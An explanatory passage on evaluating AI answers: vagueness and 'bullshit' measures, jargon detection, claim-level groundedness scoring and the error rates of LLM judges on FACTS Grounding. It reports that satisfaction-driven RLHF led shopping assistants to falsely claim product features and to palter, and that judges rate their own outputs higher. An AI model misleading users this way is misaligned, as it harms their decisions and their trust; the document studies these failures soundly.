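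LLM judges fared no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors but labelled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. Kappa between the judges and the editors was close to 0, but this isn't strong evidence against the judges, since the editors hardly agreed with one another. The results for individual passages are more informative. When GPT-5 looked only for density problems in news articles, it found 8% of the text the editors had highlighted, and 26% of the text it highlighted matched theirs. Training may help, since Qwen-7B, a small model the researchers trained for the task, had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 on passages with any kind of fault, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 for GPT-5 without examples.

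Newer models are much better than older ones at a related task, telling AI-written text from human writing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on it. Those from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 93.7% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for the oldest. The models tended to associate generic writing with machines, and specific details sometimes led them to misclassify AI-written text as human. But detecting authorship is a poor substitute for testing vagueness, because a detector could pass a vague paragraph that a person wrote or flag a precise one that a model wrote.

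### Hedging and indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models by calculating an index for a model over many statements and labeling individual answers by category.

The Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. To estimate the belief, the researchers ask the model in a separate prompt whether a statement is true and record the probability *p* that it gives to "yes". The claim *y* is 1 if the model's answer to the user asserts the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The index is based on the correlation *r* between the two:

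BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average belief in the others, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements the model asserts. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a σ of about 0.35. Its index depends on which statements it asserts:

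| Statements asserted | *r* | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| The two it believes (0.9 and 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One of each (0.9 and 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| The two it disbelieves (0.2 and 0.1) | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined |

A consistent liar gets a low index because a liar's answers depend on the truth as much as an honest speaker's do, and only the sign of *r* distinguishes them. The formula gives no result for a model that asserts everything, because μ₀ doesn't exist, even though a salesperson who says yes to every question is clearly indifferent to the truth.

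The index describes a model's behaviour over many statements, so it can't show whether a particular answer is vague. For single answers, Liang and colleagues use four categories:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent, persuasive wording without substance.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- **Paltering** is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.
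- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

An LLM judge, o3-mini, assigned the labels. To check it, the researchers recruited 1,200 people and had ten of them judge each of 30 answers per category. The people barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. They saw the conversation but not the private facts that some of the assistants had received, so they often couldn't tell what a misleading answer left out.

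The judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. For weasel words the match was 83%, but kappa was only 0.21, because most answers fell on the same side, which made chance agreement likely. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their opinion, and 89% to 96% of their verdicts agreed with the judge's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably swayed the participants.

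### How training and prompting change the measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after a form of RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the product details didn't mention a feature the customer wanted, 20.9% of Llama-3-8b's answers claimed the product had it before this training, and 84.5% did afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

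All four categories also became more common. The researchers then estimated how much each one affected the quality of the shopper's final decision, holding the other three constant. A negative estimate means the category made the decision worse.

| Category | Increase after RLHF | Effect on decision before RLHF | Effect on decision after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
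| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on decisions, and the small harm from weasel words disappeared after training. Paltering (misleading with true statements) and unverified claims caused most of the harm, but a detector that checks only style would miss them because neither requires vague wording. The results come from one simulated shop and from training that optimized for short-term satisfaction, so they don't show how far feedback training has the same effect on commercial chatbots.

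The prompt also affected how often each category appeared. Asking models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5% in GPT-4o-mini, although most models used fewer weasel words. Asking a model to serve both the user and a company made all four categories more common, with unverified claims rising by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

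The researchers found no significant effect of either prompt on the Bullshit Index, which stayed above 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. These figures need checking because the reported correlations and index values don't fit the formula, which subtracts the absolute value of the correlation from 1. For GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary prompt, the paper gives a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but that correlation would give an index of 0.52. A correlation of −0.048 would fit, and the other correlations in the same set also look ten times too large.

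### Finding jargon by word frequency

A simple way to find jargon is to look for words that seldom appear in everyday text. Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, built an online tool called the De-Jargonizer from about 250,000 BBC articles published between 2012 and 2015, with more than 90 million words. A word that appears more than 1,000 times in the collection counts as common, one that appears between 50 and 1,000 times as mid-frequency, and anything rarer as jargon. "Behavior" is common, "protein" is mid-frequency and "dendritic" is jargon. The tool colours the words of a text accordingly and gives a total score:

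score = 100 − ½ × (percentage of mid-frequency words) − (percentage of jargon words)

One scientific abstract in the paper has 16% mid-frequency words and 27% jargon, so it scores 100 − 8 − 27 = 65. A summary of the same study for general readers has 20% mid-frequency words and 8% jargon, so it scores 100 − 10 − 8 = 82.

Readability formulas can miss jargon that word frequency reveals. Shaib and colleagues measure word complexity with the Gunning fog index, which depends on sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables. The index counts "government" as complex but not "chiral", a chemist's term for a molecule that differs from its mirror image. The De-Jargonizer, which uses word frequency, classifies "government" as common and "chiral" as jargon.

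Rakedzon and colleagues ran the tool on 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two journals. In *PLOS Computational Biology*, jargon made up 10% of the words in abstracts and 8% in lay summaries. In *PLOS Genetics*, the figures were 17% and 12%. The tool detected the expected difference, though even the lay summaries were far above the 2% limit on unfamiliar words that earlier researchers recommended for good comprehension. The developers compared the tool with an established word list and found correlations of about 0.8, but they did not test whether readers understood the words.

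Rarity in the news is only a rough guide to what readers know. ISRAEL21c's *New online tool helps cut out jargon in scientific papers* mentions complaints that the tool flagged "spaceships" and proper nouns. The tool also flags "functionally", a rare form of a familiar word. It can underestimate the difficulty of ordinary words that have a technical meaning. For example, it marked "fatigue" as mid-frequency in an engineering text, where the word meant the weakening of a material under repeated stress. Because the tool checks words one at a time, it can also miss terms made of familiar words, such as "positive feedback".

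The De-Jargonizer assumes a single general audience. Rakedzon and colleagues suggest that it could be adapted to other groups by using other collections of text, so a version built from cardiology journals would probably stop flagging "myocardial". Predicting what a particular person knows would require information about them, such as what they have read or which terms they have used correctly. A patient who has had diabetes for years probably knows "HbA1c", the name of a blood sugar test, even if it rarely appears in the news.

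### When the technical term or the hedge is right

The main objection to all these detectors is that a technical term can be the most specific word available and a hedge can be accurate. *Don't dumb it down*, a paper on communication during the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that jargon conveys information precisely and efficiently, which matters in a crisis. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart problem" makes an answer easier to read but less specific, because "heart problem" also covers an irregular heartbeat, while "heart attack" keeps the meaning. A useful test for jargon is therefore whether the reader knows another term with the same meaning.

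If no suitable plain term exists, the answer can keep the technical one and explain it. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* recommends definitions suited to the audience and warns against removing all jargon, since the audience may want to learn the terms. The De-Jargonizer would flag a rare term even if the next clause explained it, so it would lower the score of an answer that taught the reader a new word. An evaluator could avoid this by describing the intended reader in a judge's prompt and having the judge look for a definition near each flagged term.

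A judge that looks for hedges can also flag answers that are accurately cautious. The prompt that Liang and colleagues gave their judge lists "some", "many", "might" and "could" as possible signs of weasel words. With this prompt, the judge found weasel words in 83% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions of political opinion. Some of those answers were probably evasive, but on a disputed question "some economists believe" may be exactly what the evidence supports, and the label doesn't distinguish evasion from accurate caution.

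Checking a hedge against the evidence can show whether it is justified. In one of the shopping conversations, a customer wants a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast, but the product details don't mention HDR for any of the three models. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended one model but admitted it wasn't certain that the model had HDR. After RLHF, it said that two of the three were "likely" to have it. Counting hedging words wouldn't distinguish these replies, but the product details justify the admission of uncertainty and don't support "likely". The assistant could also have avoided hedging by saying that the details don't mention HDR for any of the three.

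The methods differ in how much of this context they use. YapBench accounts for the question, because each prompt has its own shortest sufficient answer, but it cannot credit a caveat that a particular reader needs. The De-Jargonizer can reflect an audience through the choice of texts but ignores the evidence. Idea density and entropy account for neither the reader nor the evidence. The copy-editors in the slop study had instructions to consider a text's purpose and audience, but each had to imagine the reader, which may be one reason they disagreed. The shopping experiment used the evidence directly by comparing claims with product details. Because the researchers knew what information the assistant had, they could distinguish an honest "I don't know" from an unfounded "yes".

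## How do evaluators check an answer against its source?

In early studies, people read an answer beside its source and judged whether the source supported all of it. Later methods split the answer into claims and use a program to check each one. This is cheaper than using human judges, but every added step can change the score.

### Two questions for human raters

Researchers used to write their own instructions for raters, which made results hard to compare between papers. Rashkin and colleagues proposed a common procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), built on the "According to P, s" test. Raters answer two questions in order:

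1. Is all of the information in the answer interpretable? Raters see the answer and the conversation so far, but not the source.
2. Does the source fully support all of that information? Raters see the source only at this point, and only if they answered yes to the first question.

Hiding the source at first makes raters stricter. "The band was The Beatles" makes no sense as a reply to a question about George Harrison's age, but a rater who could see the passage might find a meaning for it and accept it. In the second step, raters check the answer against the source and reject all of it if even one detail is unsupported or the wording is misleading.

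The researchers tested AIS on replies in two sets of conversations, on news summaries, and on sentences describing tables. Five raters judged each output, and the majority decided. In one test, a question-answering model wrote answers with and without the source document. Of its interpretable answers, 88% passed with the document and 25% without it, so the procedure does detect missing support. Among interpretable news summaries, only 54% of those that journalists had supplied with their own articles passed, compared with 99% of those from a program that copied sentences from the article.

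Pairs of raters gave the same verdict on support 88% to 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Meena's specificity question. They agreed less on whether news summaries were interpretable (alpha 0.46), and on a sample of 50 summaries they agreed with two of the paper's authors on that question no more often than chance. Disagreements often came from small gaps in the source. For example, raters accepted a reply that John Mayer had created a charity, but the authors did not, because the document called the charity's creator only "mayer". Even experienced raters needed over four minutes per summary.

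### FActScore and the claim as a unit

A single verdict on a long answer hides how much of it has support. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined biographies by ChatGPT, they found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They therefore scored each answer by its claims:

score = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

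A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines.

In the original experiment, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Based on the published figures, the denominator appears to include irrelevant claims. Without them, ChatGPT would have scored about 64.5%.

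The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come close to meeting these conditions. Even so, one Wikipedia table credited a director with a single award for the film *Kick*, while the text mentioned several. Weighting claims equally is a larger problem for other uses, since a wrong dose in a medical answer would count no more than a wrong publication year.

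Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. For each claim, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model to label the claim true or false. For each of the three systems evaluated, the best version came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three. An overall score can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because claims wrongly marked true can offset claims wrongly marked false.

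### One answer through the pipeline

The systems in that experiment are now old, but later pipelines use much the same steps. Suppose a model has the passage about George Harrison from earlier and gives this answer:

"George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. He was 25 when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. It was the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall*, and it is well worth hearing."

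1. Split: a program divides the answer into six statements and drops "it is well worth hearing", which is an opinion.
2. Rewrite: it replaces "he" and "it" with names so that each claim stands alone.
3. Find evidence: it looks for the part of the source that bears on each claim.
4. Decide: it checks whether that evidence entails the claim.
5. Average: it divides the number of supported claims by the total.

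| Claim after rewriting | Evidence in the passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. | "lead guitarist of the Beatles" | Yes |
| George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | Name of his debut solo album | Yes |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968. | "released in November 1968" | Yes |
| George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | Birth date and release date | Yes |
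| *Wonderwall Music* was the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall*. | None | No |

The score is 4/5, or 0.80. The claim about the soundtrack is true, but the passage doesn't mention it, so it counts against groundedness. Other reasonable choices would give the same answer a different score:

| Choice | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The steps above | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Check whole sentences | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
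| Split the claim about the first solo album into three: he made a solo album, *Wonderwall Music* was one, and it was his first | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Leave "He was 25 when it came out" as it is, and reject it because "he" could be anyone | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Store the birth date and release date in separate passages, and check one passage at a time | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Count the opinion as an unsupported claim | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

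### How finely to split

Splitting a claim too finely can remove the context that gives it meaning. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models divide each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then look for evidence for each part. On FEVER, a set of short claims to check against Wikipedia, this reduced Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model rechecked the evidence against the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. In the tests where splitting had hurt, the recheck recovered about half of the loss on average.

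Splitting an answer too coarsely causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts was left whole, the checking model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of those parts. The best size for a claim also depends on the checker, according to research that *CREDENCE* (2026) summarises. Evaluators who split answers differently therefore can't compare their scores directly, especially since a very fine split can add trivial claims that are easy to support.

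### Pronouns and missing context

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, measured how much rewriting matters. They took a fixed set of biographies by 12 language models and changed only how the program prepared and checked the claims:

| Procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Split, then check each claim as it stands | 33.0% |
| Split, rewrite each claim, then check it | 46.0% |
| Rewrite each sentence, split it, then check each claim | 44.6% |
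| The same, but show the checker the rewritten sentence beside each claim | 61.5% |

When Wanner and colleagues compared matching claims with and without added context, about 16% of verdicts changed from false to true and 3% from true to false. Much of the difference comes from pronouns. The checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim with Susan Sarandon's name in it. Adding context can also reveal an error. The checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the version that named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

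Rewriting a claim can introduce mistakes. In one case, the program expanded "He began his wrestling career" to name the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera but added a different wrestler's real name, so the checker rejected a true claim. DnDScore, the method the paper proposes, gives the checker both versions and asks it to judge only the short one, using the longer one as context. The claim passed with this method.

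The experiment shows how much the score can change, but a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Rewriting sentences before splitting them into claims repeats the same background in several claims, so one supported fact can count more than once. Filtering out repeated claims lowered the 44.6% in the table to 40.9%.

### Claims that need two passages

Some checkers compare a claim with one passage at a time and accept it if any passage supports it. This fails for Harrison's age at the album's release if one passage gives his birth date and another gives the release date. Putting both passages in the checker's input solves that problem, but the checker may then accept a claim that mixes details of different events. For example, if one report says that a mayor opened a bridge in 2017 and another says that a minister opened a different bridge in May 2019, the checker may accept the claim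 "the mayor opened a bridge in May 2019", which the reports don't support.

Dey and Collomosse call this error "patchwork aggregation". To catch it, they used a separate entailment model to compare the full claim with every three consecutive sentences in the documents. If none strongly supported the claim, the system could withdraw its verdict. A rule like this could also reject a true claim whose evidence is spread across documents, so an evaluator has to decide which mistake matters more.

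### Sentences that need no source

It is unclear how a groundedness score should treat opinions, suggestions and questions. AIS covers only statements, and Rashkin and colleagues left replies such as "Have you heard that album?" for later work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains that VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions and suggestions.

The filter can remove a lot of text. When Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled a test set from 14 existing collections for *Verifying the Verifiers*, they had a language model discard statements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify by themselves, which removed about 42% of the examples. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't indicate what "this" refers to. Rewriting the statements before filtering them might have saved some. A filter can also discard a fact along with an opinion.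 "This chart-topping album is well worth hearing" is a recommendation, but it includes the claim that the album topped a chart, which needs a source.

### Scoring claims or whole answers

FActScore gives an answer partial credit, while AIS fails it for one unsupported detail. Min and colleagues illustrate the difference with two biographies, one with 66.7% of its claims supported and the other with 10%. A rule that requires full support would score both 0, although the first is much more accurate.

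The two scores also move apart as answers get longer. Suppose sources support 95% of a model's claims, each answer has 20 claims, and errors are independent. The chance that an answer contains no unsupported claim is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose sources support 95% of a model's claims, and an answer passes only if all its claims are supported. If each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim is equally likely to be supported regardless of the others, only about 36% of answers would pass. With five claims per answer, about 77% would pass. For 95% of the 20-claim answers to pass, sources would have to support about 99.7% of the claims.

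Errors often aren't independent. Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies, and suggest that one mistake may lead to others. Suppose 100 answers make 20 claims each, and 100 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. If every answer has one unsupported claim, no answer is fully supported, but if all the unsupported claims are in five answers, the other 95 are fully supported. The claim-level score is 95% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many answers are safe to use unchecked.

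Claim-level scores are more useful for comparing models or finding where an answer went wrong, while an answer-level score is more useful if someone will act on the whole answer, as a patient might. An answer-level score can also account for how claims combine. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries because two statements can each be supported but mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

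Splitting an answer into claims may also help a program detect degrees of error. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and made four increasingly wrong versions of each. One version gave the date of the US Declaration of Independence as 5 August 1776 instead of 4 July, and the next changed the year to 1781. Methods that checked each claim separately tracked the growing number of errors better than LLM judges did. The study compared each version with a correct answer instead of a source passage, so the result may not fully apply to groundedness.

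### Entailment classifiers and LLM judges

Evaluators usually use either an entailment classifier or an LLM judge to decide whether a source supports a claim. An entailment classifier is a model trained for this one decision. A well-known example is *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which takes one document and one sentence and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. If there are several documents, *MiniCheck* scores the sentence against each one and keeps the highest score.

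MiniCheck's developers wanted the classifier to combine evidence from different sentences. They used language models to break claims into facts and, for each fact, to write two sentences that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote one document that contained both sentences and another that left one out. The classifier learned to accept the claim when given the first document and reject it when given the second.

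| | MiniCheck | Prompted LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One document and one sentence | Anything that fits in the prompt, such as the question, the full answer, several documents and worked examples |
| Output | A number | A verdict, with reasons if requested |
| Cost of checking 13,000 claims in 2024 | $0.24 | $107 with GPT-4 |
| Typical weaknesses | Arithmetic, specialist subjects, evidence spread across documents | Cost, sensitivity to wording, reliance on memory |

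On those 13,000 claims, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7% and GPT-4's was 75.3%. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. Splitting sentences into smaller claims doubled GPT-4's cost but raised its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, and it lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by 1.4 points. Most of these sentences contained only two to four facts. Splitting can still help show which part of a sentence lacks support.

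Later comparisons found larger differences. Seo and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck against 12 general models. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 88.7, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. The gap was about three points on the collections MiniCheck's developers had used, but almost 16 on CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and other complex material.

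*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) showed that a much smaller classifier can compete with larger models if it writes out its reasoning first. The model has 1 billion weights and reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for the larger MiniCheck and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without worked examples. A version trained to give only the verdict reached 57.5%. Both the reasoning model and MiniCheck did hardly better than guessing on claims made from school maths problems, getting 52.2% and 51.3% right. Such a classifier might therefore misjudge the claim that Harrison was 25, because checking it requires subtraction.

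Classifiers can also struggle with unfamiliar subjects. In tests on financial claims, *FISCAL* (2025) reports an F1 of 67 for MiniCheck, 86 for a version trained on financial examples, and 90 for GPT-4o. A classifier may also reject a fair paraphrase. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), one person and two LLM judges examined 50 sentences that MiniCheck had scored low in résumé summaries. All three judged that most were paraphrases, so the number of flagged sentences overstated how much was unsupported.

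LLM judges cost more, and how much more depends on the number of calls. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) puts a typical call to GPT-4.1 at about $0.014, so checking 20 claims separately would cost about $0.28 per answer. Checking all 20 in one call would be cheaper, but the judge would have to keep track of more at once.

Larger models do not always check claims more accurately. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the same 300 claims, with the same evidence for each claim. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156, mainly because it declined to decide more often. Asking the smaller model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and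 taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196.

The researchers also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The systems they tested still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct because the models remembered the relevant facts, but a groundedness score should still count those claims as unsupported.

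## How reliable are automatic groundedness scores?

Most groundedness scores depend on an LLM judge, and people check few of its verdicts. Google's researchers checked a sample of verdicts for FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well their answers keep to a document. Their figures are detailed enough to estimate how much the judges' mistakes distort the scores.

### How FACTS Grounding works

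*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each prompt contains a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. For example, one prompt supplies a text about robots that clean skyscraper windows and asks how they work and what they mean for window cleaners. The documents have up to 32,000 tokens but average 2,500, so the overall score reflects mostly short documents. The prompt writers avoided requests that require mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, which removes some of the cases that are hardest for automatic checkers.

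The model under test writes a long answer, and each judge passes or fails the whole answer. In the first version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unsupported claim fails an answer, though sentences that need no source, such as greetings, don't count. Each judge scores the model by the share of answers it passes, and the model's final score is the average across judges. A separate filter fails answers that evade the request.

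### How often the judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge on about 400 answers that people had already rated. The choice of prompt made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted 94% of the ungrounded answers as grounded when prompted for a single verdict on the whole answer, but only 32% when prompted to be strict, label every sentence and quote the supporting text.

The researchers chose prompts for the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on grounded and ungrounded answers. They did not rely on accuracy alone because most of the answers were grounded, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right about 85% of the time. The worse prompt was also right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the better one, but its macro-F1 was 52, compared with 70.

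In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced a second version with the same 1,719 prompts and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 human-rated answers, both judges had a macro-F1 of about 65. Their F1 on ungrounded answers was only 46 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out the underlying counts:

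| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers it passed | 210 of 252 | 183 of 252 |
| Ungrounded answers it failed | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| All answers it failed | 75 | 115 |
| Share of those that were ungrounded | 44% | 40% |

Most of the answers that each judge failed were grounded, according to the human raters, so a developer who used these verdicts to find bad answers would mostly read good ones. A failing verdict is still some evidence that an answer is ungrounded, because only 21% of all the answers were. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be the raters' mistakes, since human raters don't always agree with each other.

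Another way to test a judge is to write cases with a known right verdict. Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, built 144 such cases around seven ways a grounded answer can go wrong. Existing evaluation frameworks often missed important failures, even with GPT-4 as the judge. Some open models agreed closely with GPT-4's scores but did poorly on the test cases, so agreement with a stronger judge is not enough to validate a weaker one. Training Llama 3 on GPT-4's written reasoning made it a better judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that judges improve substantially when given human-labelled examples of unsupported answers.

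### What judge errors do to a score

Two error rates determine how a judge's mistakes affect a model's score. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of grounded answers that the judge fails, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ungrounded answers that it passes. If *p* is the true share of grounded answers, the judge passes two groups, the grounded answers it gets right and the ungrounded answers it gets wrong:

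measured score = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR

In the first version of FACTS Grounding, the Gemini judge rejected 5.2% of grounded answers and passed 56.5% of ungrounded ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 are grounded. The judge would pass about 758 of those 800 and 113 of the other 200, so the model would score 87% instead of 80%.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the gap between two models:

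measured score = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × *p*

Each extra point of true groundedness adds only 1 − FNR − FPR points to the score. For this judge that is 0.38, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.8 points in the score. The table applies the formula to all five judges, using their error rates on human-rated answers.

| Judge | FNR | FPR | Score if 70% are grounded | Score if 80% are grounded | Score if 90% are grounded |
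|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 5.2% | 56.5% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 17.2% | 32.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 11.3% | 45.2% | 75.6% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 16.7% | 51.5% | 73.8% | 77.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 27.4% | 32.4% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 68.6% |

Claude gives an accurate score of 80.0% to a model with 80% grounded answers only because it happens to reject as many grounded answers as it accepts ungrounded ones. Its scores still understate the gap between that model and one with more or fewer grounded answers.

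If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, the formula can also run backwards:

*p* = (measured score − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The published scores allow a rough check of this correction. On the public prompts, before evasive answers were filtered out, the three original judges gave GPT-4o's answers scores of 86.7% (Gemini), 71.7% (GPT-4o) and 79.2% (Claude). These differ by up to 15 points, but the corrected figures are 79%, 78% and 78%. The corrected figures agree less closely for Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 91%, 98% and 91%.

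The correction's accuracy depends on that of the error rates, which are estimated from small samples. The published rates for the first version are consistent with a sample containing 62 ungrounded answers, of which the Gemini judge marked 35 as grounded. With so few cases, the judge's FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%. To estimate an FPR near 50% to within 5 points, an evaluator would need people to identify nearly 400 ungrounded answers. If one answer in five is ungrounded, they would have to rate about 2,000 answers to find that many.

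A judge's error rates can also differ between sets of answers. When Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro again on their own set of 320 answers, it passed about 85% of the ungrounded ones. Correcting the new scores with the old rate of 56.5% would give the wrong result. A judge may also make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so using a single correction for the whole leaderboard could rank the models in the wrong order.

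### The scores and what they hide

Cheng and colleagues report these grounding scores for December 2025, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |

The middle three are too close to rank. Most of the intervals are about as wide as one would expect from the sample size alone (1,719 prompts), so they appear to leave out uncertainty about the judges.

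Averaging the two judges' error rates gives an FNR of 22% and an FPR of 42%, so a true gap of 10 points would show up as only 3.6 points. If those rates held for every model, the 4.6 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would correspond to a true gap of about 13. A model whose answers were all fully grounded would score only 78%, because the judges would wrongly fail the rest. The low scores on the leaderboard therefore don't necessarily mean the models have much room to improve.

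The rates probably don't hold for every model. They imply that even a model with no grounded answers would score 42%, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%. The filter for evasive answers may explain some of the gap, but it lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points in the first version. The judges may have been stricter with o4-mini's answers than with those in the validation set, but the 42% is also uncertain because that set was small.

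Later models have scored higher. On 25 March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first, with 76.17%. That is close to the estimated ceiling of 78%. If that estimate is right, this version of the test may soon be unable to distinguish between the best models.

Scores from the two versions can't be compared, even though the prompts are identical, because the new judges more often mark grounded answers as ungrounded. The best model in the first paper, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%, and the best in December 2025 scored 74.2%. The change of judges could explain this drop, since by the formula a model with 90% of its answers grounded would average 84% with the three original judges and 74% with the two new ones.

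Scores from both versions are still published under the same name. The *FACTS Grounding* page on LLM Stats, a benchmark-tracking site, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently from the first version, while Cheng and colleagues report 69.9% for the same model. To compare an old model with a new one, an evaluator would have to run the same judges on both models' answers.

### Judges that favour their own answers

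A judge may also be lenient towards answers from its own model. In the first version, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23 points higher on average than those of other models. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a sentence when writing an answer may misread it the same way when judging. This leniency would raise the FPR only for that model's answers, so it could change the order of the leaderboard.

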